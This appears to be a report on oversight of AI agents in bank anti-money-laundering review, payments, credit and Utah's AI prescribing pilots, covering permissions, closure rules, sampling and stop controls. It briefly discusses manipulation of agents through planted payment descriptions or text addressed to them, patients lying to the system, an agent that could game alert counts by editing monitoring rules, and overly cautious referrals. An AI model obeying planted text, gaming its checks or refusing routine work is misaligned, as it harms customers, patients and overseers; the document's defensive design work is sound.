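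### Why a person should decide whether to report a customer

The decision to file a report should stay with a person. The Dutch Banking Association says analysts currently take a meaningful part in every such decision, even when a model raised the alert.

The law is less explicit about human involvement. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains in answers issued jointly with the bank regulators that a bank must report transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a customer designed them to evade reporting rules. The answers don't say that a human has to form the suspicion. From July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require meaningful human intervention in some related automated decisions, such as refusing a customer or blocking a transaction.

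The best reason to involve a person is that the customer can't defend herself. A report gives her name to the authorities, and the bank generally isn't allowed to tell her about it. Someone therefore has to question the evidence on her behalf before the bank files the report. Closing an alert doesn't harm her, so an agent can do that alone if the bank has a way to find alerts that were wrongly closed.

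### What banks have disclosed

ING's disclosure is the closest to this example. In Computer Weekly's *ING Bank transforming operations through agentic AI*, chief operating officer Marnix van Stiphout said that analytics already help the Dutch bank close standard alerts faster, leaving the risky ones for people. He didn't say whether the software closes any alerts by itself. The 25 percent productivity gain he cited was for AI in operations generally.

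At First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), agents gather information from several systems for the bank's investigators to analyse. The bank says the agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, according to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026). *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, from the supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, gives the 50 percent figure only for sanctions alerts and extra checks on higher-risk customers.

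Goldman Sachs gives agents more freedom to make choices, though in client vetting and trade accounting rather than alert review. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, described "micro decisions within boundaries", such as when an agent built on Anthropic's Claude decides that a client must supply another document. Goldman combines the agents with rule-based systems and human oversight. Argenti said the same staff could handle five to ten times as many cases, but gave no measurements.

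FStech's *Lloyds expands AI fraud defences after blocking £1bn* reports that agents at Lloyds check identities and transactions and look for signs of a scam while staff talk to customers, and that the staff make the final decision. Lloyds prevented the £1 billion of fraud in 2025, before it announced these agents, so the figure isn't evidence that they work. ABN AMRO limits its tool to helping analysts. The tool summarises conversations with clients, according to the bank's *How AI helps us create long-term value*.

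Suppliers make bolder claims. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agent platform can resolve up to 95 percent of alerts from checks on sanctions, political exposure and negative news. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* says its tool saves FNBO, an Omaha bank, 11 to 13 minutes per fraud case, or 35 to 40 percent. Unit21's *Agentic AI for AML Compliance* says that one client, Nexo, automated 57 percent of its alert reviews. But in the process Unit21 describes, an analyst still reviews and approves the agent's recommendation, so a person may still check the reviews counted as automated.

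Neither the banks nor the suppliers report what share of closed alerts should have been escalated. Research suggests it could be substantial. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the best version of a language-model system had an F1 score of 0.62 on escalation. F1 combines the share of suspicious alerts the system escalates with the share of its escalations that are justified. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss 38 percent of the alerts it should escalate. A system with the same score could also catch 90 percent of them, but slightly more than half of its escalations would be false alarms. A bank should prefer the second system, because a false alarm takes an analyst some time to review, while a missed case may never be discovered.

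### The registry entry

Suppose the bank with the refund agent also receives 1,000 money-laundering alerts a day and wants a second agent to close the easy ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | aml-alerts-01 |
| Owner | Ruth Adler, head of transaction monitoring |
| Purpose | Review alerts on personal and small-business customers |
| May read | The alert; the customer's profile; twelve months of transactions; the outcomes of earlier alerts |
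| May write | Close or escalate an alert; add a note to it |
| May not | File a report; contact a customer; block an account; change a customer's risk rating or a monitoring rule |
| Autonomy limit | Close alerts that meet every closure rule; escalate the rest |
| Credential | Issued to this agent only; expires after one hour |

The agent can't contact customers because even a question about a deposit could warn a launderer. It also can't read earlier suspicious activity reports. Instead, the policy engine checks whether one exists and, if so, sends the alert to an analyst.

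If the agent could edit the monitoring rules, it could reduce the number of alerts by making the monitoring worse.

### Closure rules and escalation triggers

When the agent proposes to close an alert, the policy engine allows it only if all of these are true:

1. The monitoring rule behind the alert is on an approved list, which excludes sanctions and terrorist financing.
2. A separate model gives the alert a low risk score.
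3. The flagged transactions total less than $50,000.
4. The bank hasn't rated the customer high-risk or reported her before, and has no open investigation of her.
5. The agent has chosen an explanation from a fixed list and attached evidence for it from the bank's own records.

The fifth rule matters because launderers can write the payment descriptions that the agent reads. A description such as "salary, already checked by compliance" proves nothing, whereas a year of payments from a known employer is some evidence of a salary.

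The agent must also escalate when it finds evidence against its explanation, can't identify who received the money, or reads text that seems to be addressed to it. The engine can't check these conditions reliably, so the bank has to test whether the agent escalates when they occur. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* changes a small, plausible detail of a case and checks whether the recommendation and the stated reasons change to match. The bank could use the same method, for example by replacing the known employer with a company formed last month. If the agent still closes the alert as a salary payment, it probably isn't using the evidence it cites.

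### What the record holds

The record has the same basic fields as the one for the refund, plus the monitoring rule, the risk score and the explanation the agent chose. It also lists supporting, contradicting and missing evidence separately, as *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* does. If the "contradicting" field is empty, either there was nothing to find or the agent didn't look, and the reviewer can use the list of sources the agent opened to help decide which.

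FinCEN doesn't require banks to document a decision not to file a report, and says a short statement is usually enough if they do. A bank whose agent closes 700 alerts a day needs more detailed records to find its own mistakes. Supervisors also look at individual cases. In July, the Dutch central bank, DNB (2026), fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for serious shortcomings in monitoring some high-risk customers, and used five customer files to illustrate the shortcomings.

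### What a 2 percent error rate means

Suppose the agent closes 700 of the 1,000 daily alerts and people handle the other 300. If 2 percent of the agent's closures are wrong, it misses 14 cases a day.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alerts were suspicious. If 50 of the 1,000 deserved escalation, the agent has closed 28 percent of them. The Dutch Banking Association gives catching 95 percent as an example of a target. To meet it here, the agent could miss only two or three cases a day, or about 0.36 percent of the alerts it closes.

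Analysts miss cases too, and the association considers it unrealistic to expect a new system to catch everything the old one did. It asks for a net improvement instead. To tell whether the agent is one, the bank should take a sample of alerts closed by analysts and check them the same way it checks the agent's.

#### A random sample

If analysts recheck a random 10 percent of the agent's closures, they look at 70 a day and find, on average, 1.4 of the 14 wrongly closed alerts. The other 12.6 stay closed. On about 23 percent of days, the sample contains no errors.

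The sample is much more useful for estimating the error rate. After 20 working days, analysts have checked 1,400 closures. If they have found 28 errors, the estimated rate is 2 percent, and the true rate is probably between about 1.4 and 2.9 percent.

That estimate is too low if the analysts miss errors. If they recognise only 70 percent of wrong closures, a true rate of 2 percent will look like 1.4 percent. The Dutch Banking Association warns that banks often review sampled cases in a simplified way, for example without contacting the client, so the results aren't equivalent to those of a full investigation. The bank can plant errors to estimate what share the analysts catch, then correct the estimated error rate.

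#### A sample aimed at risky closures

Analysts find more errors if they check the alerts most likely to contain them. Fintech News Hong Kong describes a bank that uses machine learning to score and prioritise its alerts and gives each customer a risk score from 0 to 1. Our bank could use similar scores to rank the closed alerts. Suppose the riskiest 140 contain 10 of the 14 errors and the other 560 contain 4.

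| Daily check | Reviews | Errors found | Errors still missed | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 70 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 50 |
| 56 of the riskiest 140, and 14 of the rest | 70 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 17 |
| Random 10%, plus 56 more of the riskiest | 126 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 23 |
| All of the riskiest 140 | 140 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. With the same 70 reviews, the aimed sample finds about three times as many errors as the random one, but it is worse at measuring the error rate. Dividing 4.1 errors by 70 reviews gives 5.9 percent, far above the true 2 percent, because the sample over-represents risky cases. The bank can correct for this by calculating a rate for each group and weighting it by the group's size. The rate for the 560 safer closures would still be very uncertain. After 20 days, analysts would have checked 280 closures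 from that group and found perhaps two errors, which is compatible with anything from one to 14 missed cases a day.

The ranking can also be wrong. If the scoring model doesn't recognise a new laundering method, it will rank those cases as safe, and an aimed sample will include few of them. The bank should therefore use the third arrangement, with a full random sample to measure errors and extra reviews to catch them. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing all 1,000 would take analysts 333 hours a day. With the agent, they need 100 hours for their own 300 alerts and 42 for the checks. If 8.6 missed cases a day are too many, the bank could use some of the 191 hours saved to review all of the riskiest closures.

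### When the agent has to stop closing alerts

In this case, a stop can be mild. The agent keeps gathering evidence and recommending outcomes, but an analyst makes each decision. The bank could trigger this automatically when any of the following happens:

- Analysts find 14 or more errors in a week's random sample of 350.
- The agent closes more than 800 alerts in a day.
- A source of data, such as the list of international transfers, is missing or out of date.
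- Someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

At an error rate of 2 percent, the first condition would cause a false alarm in about 1 percent of weeks. If the rate doubled to 4 percent, the condition would stop the agent in just over half of weeks, so the bank would typically need about two weeks to notice. The extra reviews of risky closures might show the problem sooner if the bank compares their results with those of earlier weeks.

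Pausing the agent takes up a lot of analysts' time but does little immediate harm, because the monitored transactions have already happened. A bank generally has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. Analysts could spend a few days working through the riskiest alerts first without missing a deadline.

### One wrongly closed alert

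On Monday, 9 November 2026, the agent closes an alert on a car-parts dealer. He had deposited $9,200, $9,600 and $9,400 in cash on three days of the previous week. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, so the dealer may be structuring his deposits to avoid a report, which is a crime. FinCEN says that amounts near the threshold aren't enough on their own to require a suspicious activity report. The agent's explanation is that the deposits match the dealer's deposits over the past twelve months.

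The next day, the closure comes up in the random sample. The analyst opens the dealer's profile and sees a declared turnover of $600,000 a year, or about $11,500 a week. The dealer had deposited $28,200 in one week. She reopens the alert and sends it to an investigator.

She then uses the audit trail to find out why the agent closed the alert. The record shows that the agent opened the deposits and the earlier alerts, but not the declared turnover. Replaying the decision with version 8 of the closure rules gives "allow", so the policy engine worked as the bank had configured it. Rule 5 required evidence from the bank's own records, and the old deposits met that requirement. The agent had also closed four earlier alerts on the same dealer with the same explanation, and each closure made the next one look more normal.

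Adler removes that explanation from the permitted list the same afternoon, so alerts of this kind go to analysts while the agent continues to close others. Her team then writes version 9, which requires a second source, such as declared turnover or invoices, for any explanation based on past behaviour. The agent's earlier closures no longer count as evidence, and the third alert on any customer within a year goes to a person.

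The bank still has to find similar cases. In the 60 working days that version 8 was in force, the agent closed 42,000 alerts, 1,800 of them with this explanation. The team collects the extra evidence for those 1,800 and runs them through version 9, which would have sent 240 to an analyst. Analysts spend 80 hours reviewing these and escalate 30. They also check a random sample of the other 1,560, in case version 9 has a gap too.

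The deadline for reporting the dealer runs from when the bank detects suspicious facts, but FinCEN's answers don't address whether an agent can "detect" them on the bank's behalf. The cautious choice is to count from 9 November, when the agent read the deposits, and file by 9 December if the investigator decides a report is needed. Lawyers should also check whether the four earlier alerts mean the deadline has already passed.

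Proposed rules may affect how a supervisor would treat the fault. FinCEN (2026) proposes distinguishing faults in the design of a bank's programme from faults in its operation. The missing turnover check is a design fault, whereas an agent getting round a sound rule would be an operational fault. The Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). One bad closure looks isolated, but 30 from the same rule may not, so the bank should keep evidence of how quickly it searched for other bad closures.

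### Payments

Checking afterwards is far less useful for payments. If the agent made 700 payments a day of $2,000 each and 2 percent were wrong, $28,000 would be paid out in error daily. Checking a random 10 percent of payments would find $2,800 of it on average, possibly after the recipient had moved the money. The bank should therefore rely mainly on the caps, approval points and delays described earlier.

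The bank also has to know whose agent is paying. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' warning that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. For example, the law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that authentication rules assume a person will enter a PIN or respond to a notification, and that many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payments as a sign of account takeover. Freshfields suggests giving the agent a token that proves the customer has authenticated herself and works only for a limited time and purpose.

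JPMorganChase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have for now restricted or blocked customers' third-party agents, according to *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026). The banks said they had difficulty telling authorised activity from a rogue agent's. A control plane doesn't solve this by itself, because a bank can register its own agents but not every agent its customers use.

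### Credit decisions

When a bank reports a customer for money laundering, the customer isn't supposed to find out. The Dutch Banking Association cites a case, involving the online bank bunq, that confirmed that anti-money-laundering duties can outweigh a customer's request for a detailed explanation of a model. By contrast, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused loan applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them.

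An agent's written reasoning is too unreliable to use as the basis for that letter. The bank could have the agent collect payslips and check them for inconsistencies, but make the decision using written rules or a scoring model whose main factors the bank can calculate. The applicant can check and dispute a reason such as "Your debt payments would take 48 percent of your income." The FSB's draft found that banks were more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they were concerned about explaining those decisions.

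Sampling also has to change, because the bank will eventually see missed payments from a borrower who can't repay, but will never learn that someone it wrongly refused would have repaid. Reviewers should therefore check refusals at least as carefully as approvals, and compare error rates between groups of applicants. If the agent misreads payslips from one large employer, for example, the bank should reopen every refusal that relied on them and write to the applicants again.

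## Worked example in healthcare: an agent that prescribes

Unlike a wrongly closed bank alert, a wrong prescription can't be reversed once the patient has used the medicine. Utah nevertheless lets AI prescribe in a few pilots. Physicians check every case at first, then fewer as evidence builds up. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets up each pilot with the licensing regulator, and together they suspend specific rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time.

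### Renewing existing prescriptions

The startup Doctronic began the first pilot in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for 192 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A clinician must already have prescribed the medicine. The AI can't change the dose, and the list contains no controlled substances. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still includes the word "Draft".

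Each request goes through the same steps:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity, so that nobody can collect extra refills through several accounts.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to the verified identity.
3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network for prescription records, and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.
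4. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The AI approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

Under the original agreement, physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it did. They would then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance to the next step, and the office must approve the change.

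That change fixes a weakness. Five of the 192 medicines prevent blood clots. If they made up 4 percent of renewals, only about ten of the first 250 renewals would be for these medicines, and finding no errors in ten renewals is compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent.

#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians checked the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the ones the first disagreed with. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

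The second physician saw only cases that the first had doubted, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician some cases that the first had accepted.

In the other 28 percent of cases, the AI didn't recommend renewal. Physicians considered 31 percent of its clinical referrals overly cautious. If that share applies to all 28 percent, about nine requests in every 100 went to a physician unnecessarily, while about two in 100 were renewals that neither physician supported. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more. Patients with routine requests would wait less, but more doubtful renewals would probably be approved, and the first five months' results would no longer describe the system in use.

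Doctronic must report each month how many renewals and refusals it made, how often physicians agreed with each, and any complaints or harm it learns of. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the AI. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

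### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment. Patients pay $4.99, upload photos of their face and answer questions about their health, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. They then report their progress every week.

The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. The system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the treatment.

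*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy describes a process that is stricter in some respects. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss none of the hard exclusions "across hundreds of cases". The last stage has a monthly sample of at least 10 percent.

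A pass mark of 95 percent agreement means little without a definition of agreement. Doctronic's AI would fail on its 91 percent figure and pass on its 97 percent figure. The regulator and the company should choose the definition before they see any results.

Nolla files monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports. It must report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to checking every prescription. Returning to physician checks is a useful stop control because patients can still get treatment while the company investigates. Nolla's pilot began only in October, so the published results on staged oversight come from Doctronic's pilot.

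### Who is liable for a mistake

Utah has waived some of its own enforcement, but patients can still sue. The state's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Before they enrol a patient, companies must also insure themselves against harm from AI-initiated care or set aside their own money to cover it.

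Every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name. In Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. The office's FAQ therefore isn't quite right, in Doctronic's case, to describe the physicians' licensing standards as "untouched". The named physician could still be sued, but the agreement reduces her risk in prescribing under her name without seeing the decisions.

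Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. A hospital in a state without a waiver like Utah's should have a clinician approve every prescription, which would keep its agent in the first stage permanently.

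### What each stage can show

As with the refund agent's 598 clean cases, an error-free record puts an upper limit on the error rate. For 100 independent cases, the limit is about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, because at a 3 percent error rate the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

| Stage of the acne pilot | When physicians check | What a clean result shows |
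|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Before the patient gets the medicine | The error rate is probably below about 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Afterwards | The rate across all 500 is probably below about 0.6% |
| Later patients | Afterwards, for a sample | Little from one week: a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of containing any error when 1% of cases are wrong |

A rate of 0.6 percent would still mean 60 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. The hospital can learn more from the weekly samples by combining them. If 1 percent of cases were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in ten weekly samples in a row would be less than 1 percent. But a ten-week total can obscure a fault that began in the tenth week, so the hospital should look at the latest weeks separately after any change to the agent.

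These limits assume that reviewers recognise every error. If one reviewer catches 70 percent of errors, a clean record in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 4.2 percent. With two such reviewers working independently, that limit falls to about 3.2 percent, which is a good argument for Utah's use of two physicians.

#### Exclusions that hardly ever come up

The requirement to miss no hard exclusions is a weak test, because few patients have one. If three of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the agent overlooks one pregnancy in five, it still has a 51 percent chance of catching all three. The hospital should therefore test each exclusion before launch with several hundred invented patients, including some whose records contradict their answers. Three hundred such tests without a miss would indicate a miss rate below about 1 percent, at least for patients like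 those in the tests.

#### Rare harms

Suppose a treatment causes a severe reaction in one patient in 10,000. A pilot with 500 patients has about a 5 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The pilot would need around 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95 percent. For harms this rare, a hospital has to rely on what researchers already know about the medicine, which is a reason to start with old, well-studied creams rather than a new drug.

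#### Harms that appear later

A physician who reviews a prescription on the day the AI writes it can judge the decision but not whether the treatment works. Acne creams often take about 12 weeks to work. If 50 patients enrolled each week, the 500th would join in week ten, so the pilot could meet its targets for agreement and exclusions before anyone had completed 12 weeks of treatment.

The hospital could require 12-week results from the first 100 patients before it lets the agent prescribe without prior approval. Some harms would take longer to appear. For example, heavy use of clindamycin can encourage resistant bacteria, which may infect people who never used the service. Reviewing individual cases won't reveal that, so someone has to compare prescribing and infection data over several years.

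### A control plane for a prescribing agent

Suppose a hospital in Utah obtains a similar waiver and registers an agent called acne-rx-01. The agent may read the patient's age, allergies, pregnancy status, current medicines and earlier acne treatment. Each credential it gets covers one patient, since health privacy rules and common sense are both reasons not to give it every record. It may propose a prescription and write a note, but it may not edit the allergy or pregnancy fields, because it could then remove facts that should prevent a prescription.

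The prescribing tool accepts a patient, a product from the approved list and a quantity of one tube. It has no field for any other drug, so the agent cannot order isotretinoin, even if someone persuades it to try. Before each prescription, the policy engine checks the conditions below.

| Condition | Source of the fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Verified identity | The agent can't prescribe |
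| Pregnant, breastfeeding or no answer today | The patient's answer and the record | The agent can't prescribe |
| Allergy to the product, or a harmful interaction | The record, pharmacy data and the patient's own list of medicines | The agent can't prescribe |
| Severe acne | Severity score from the photographs | The agent can't prescribe |
| Score just below the limit, or blurred photographs | The same score and an image check | A clinician reviews the proposal |
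| Sources disagree, or the patient changes an answer | Saved answers and the record | A clinician reviews the proposal |
| Swelling, severe burning or a new pregnancy | Weekly check-in | A clinician calls the same day |
| No improvement after 12 weeks | Check-ins and photographs | A clinician takes over |
| The patient asks for a person | Any message | A clinician takes over, with no reason needed |

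When a hard exclusion applies, the clinician starts from the beginning and doesn't see a proposal from the agent. If she saw one, she might approve a cream that the agent should not have suggested.

Patients have a reason to lie to such a system. Someone who answers "yes" to the pregnancy question and gets no prescription can start again and answer "no". The control plane should keep the first answer and send the case to a clinician.

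The limit on severity is the weakest exclusion. Nolla's system refers patients who score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. The engine can apply that limit exactly, but the score may come from an AI model's reading of the photographs. If the model gives 3.4 to a patient whom a dermatologist would score at 4, the engine applies the rule correctly but the patient gets the wrong treatment. The hospital should compare the model's scores with dermatologists' scores before launch, with a separate comparison for dark skin, where inflammation often looks less red.

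#### What the record needs

The basic fields are the same as for a refund. A prescription also needs the following:

- the patient's answers, with the time of each;
- the photographs, the severity score and the version of the model that produced it;
- each exclusion the engine checked, and the source it used;
- the product, strength and quantity;
- the named prescriber and, separately, any clinician who actually reviewed the case;
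- the weekly check-ins and the result after 12 weeks.

The record has separate fields for the prescriber and the reviewer because, if it held only the prescriber's name, an investigator might assume that the prescriber had looked at the photographs. The 12-week result links the decision to its outcome, and the hospital needs that link before it can reduce oversight.

#### One patient, two correct decisions

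On 12 October, a 27-year-old patient says she isn't pregnant, which matches her record. The agent prescribes a tube of tretinoin cream, and a physician approves it. On 16 November, she mentions in her weekly check-in that she is pregnant. Doctors usually advise against tretinoin during pregnancy as a precaution. The control plane blocks any further prescription and sends her a message that the hospital's clinicians wrote in advance, asking her to stop using the cream. A clinician calls her that afternoon.

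Nobody made a mistake in October, but if the agent had ordered three automatic refills, the pharmacy could have kept supplying the cream even after the control plane had blocked the agent. With each prescription limited to one tube, the engine repeats the pregnancy question before every new supply.

#### Reaching a person

Utah requires its pilots to give patients free access to a physician by telehealth at any hour. The hospital should put that option on every screen and print a phone number on the label, since a patient with a swollen face may not want to open an app. Pharmacists need a direct line too. If no clinician is available, the agent should stop writing new prescriptions but keep accepting reports of side effects and telling patients with urgent symptoms where to get help. The hospital can test this by having a staff member pose as a patient and ask for a doctor at three in the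 morning.

Utah's office says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", but that is hard to achieve. If a clinician's time costs $2 a minute, a ten-minute call costs $20, about as much as the company gets from four $4.99 payments. The company saves money whenever it refers fewer patients, whatever the terms of its agreement with the state. Regulators should watch for a falling referral rate and have outside clinicians check some of the patients the agent didn't refer.

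### The case for stages, and the objections

Better access to care is the strongest argument for these pilots. Doctronic's proposal to the state notes that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) repeats survey figures from the company's blog that put the average wait for a new patient in major American cities at about 26 days, which is longer than a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets can safely wait.

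The savings are less certain. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that people not taking their medicines costs the health system $100 billion, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. But he included patients who can't afford the medicine, and a faster renewal doesn't help them.

The pilots also produce evidence that regulators couldn't get from a company's own tests. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, but real patients may forget to mention an allergy or stop using a cream because it stings. In stage one, regulators can learn how the AI handles such patients while a physician can still block a bad prescription.

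Medical bodies have objected from the start. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine depends on "judgment, context, and accountability". N. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he didn't consider renewals "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". Clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than current practice. This argument works for a stable patient on a familiar drug, but it doesn't cover Nolla's AI, which first has to decide whether a rash is acne.

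In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. The state replied that it vets each company's safety plan thoroughly. It later set up a working group with the board, and KSL reports that board members helped develop Nolla's pilot. These steps address the board's complaint about consultation, but not its concerns about supervision. Whether those concerns are justified depends on the data, and in the published results the company's own physicians evaluated Doctronic's product. The state has begun an independent review.

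The choice of drugs is also open to criticism. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, point out that Doctronic's list includes corticosteroids, hormones and anticlotting agents. The state has removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, but its published changes don't mention the anticlotting drugs. Removing those isn't obviously safer, since a patient who can't renew one may have a stroke. A reasonable compromise for these drugs is to let the AI collect the information and have a physician approve each renewal within hours, even after other groups of medicines no longer need that approval.

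The consumer group Public Citizen called the renewal pilot "a dangerous first step toward more autonomous medical practice". The companies are considering expansion, and Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control. Evidence from adults with mild acne is almost no help in judging the risk of blood clots from a contraceptive pill, so each new use should begin again at stage one. With that condition, the staged approach seems sensible for acne creams, where most errors do little harm and patients can stop the treatment themselves, but 100 or even 500 supervised cases would be far too few for a medicine that can kill.

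### Clinical notes

A doctor's signature on clinical notes drafted by an agent has the usual weaknesses of an approval point, although the agent appears safer because she signs each note before it enters the record. Suppose she signs 100 notes a week, two contain a serious error, and she catches 70 percent of such errors. About 30 notes with serious errors would still enter the record each year.

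The damage often happens later, when someone relies on the note. If a draft omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor who was in the room may remember it, but a prescribing agent that reads the note next month will have only the note. The control plane should keep unsigned drafts away from other agents, link each statement to the part of the conversation it came from, and stop the drafting agent from changing the allergy list. The doctor should confirm a new allergy or a changed dose separately, because a doctor skimming three paragraphs can easily miss a wrong number.

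Reducing oversight in stages makes little sense here because the doctor has to sign every note. She should still read each one when there is evidence of a low error rate, but that evidence should change which passages the software highlights for her.

### Insurance authorisation

Many American insurers require approval before they pay for a scan or an operation. An agent that handles these requests can harm patients by refusing care or by taking too long. A prescribing agent can safely send a doubtful case to a clinician if one is free, but an authorisation agent that refers too many cases creates a queue, and patients go without treatment while they wait.

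Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day, and its agent approves 850 immediately and refers 150 to clinicians. At 12 minutes each, the referrals take 30 hours to review, which requires five clinicians with six productive hours each. If the insurer employs only three, they complete 90 cases a day and the backlog grows by 60 a day. After five working days, 300 patients are waiting and a new request takes more than three days to reach a clinician, even if the agent has made no errors.

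The insurer should reduce oversight only for approvals, where a mistake costs mostly money. Several states require a clinician to decide medical denials, however well the agent has performed. A clean record on denials would also be weak evidence that the agent decides them correctly, because few patients appeal. Cigna expected few appeals when its doctors signed denials in bulk.

The control plane should measure the time from request to decision, including the slowest 5 percent of cases, and alert a manager before a deadline passes. If the agent or the policy engine fails, a prescribing system should stop writing prescriptions, but an insurer could approve low-cost requests automatically until the service returns, because paying for some unnecessary scans would usually do less harm than making everyone wait.
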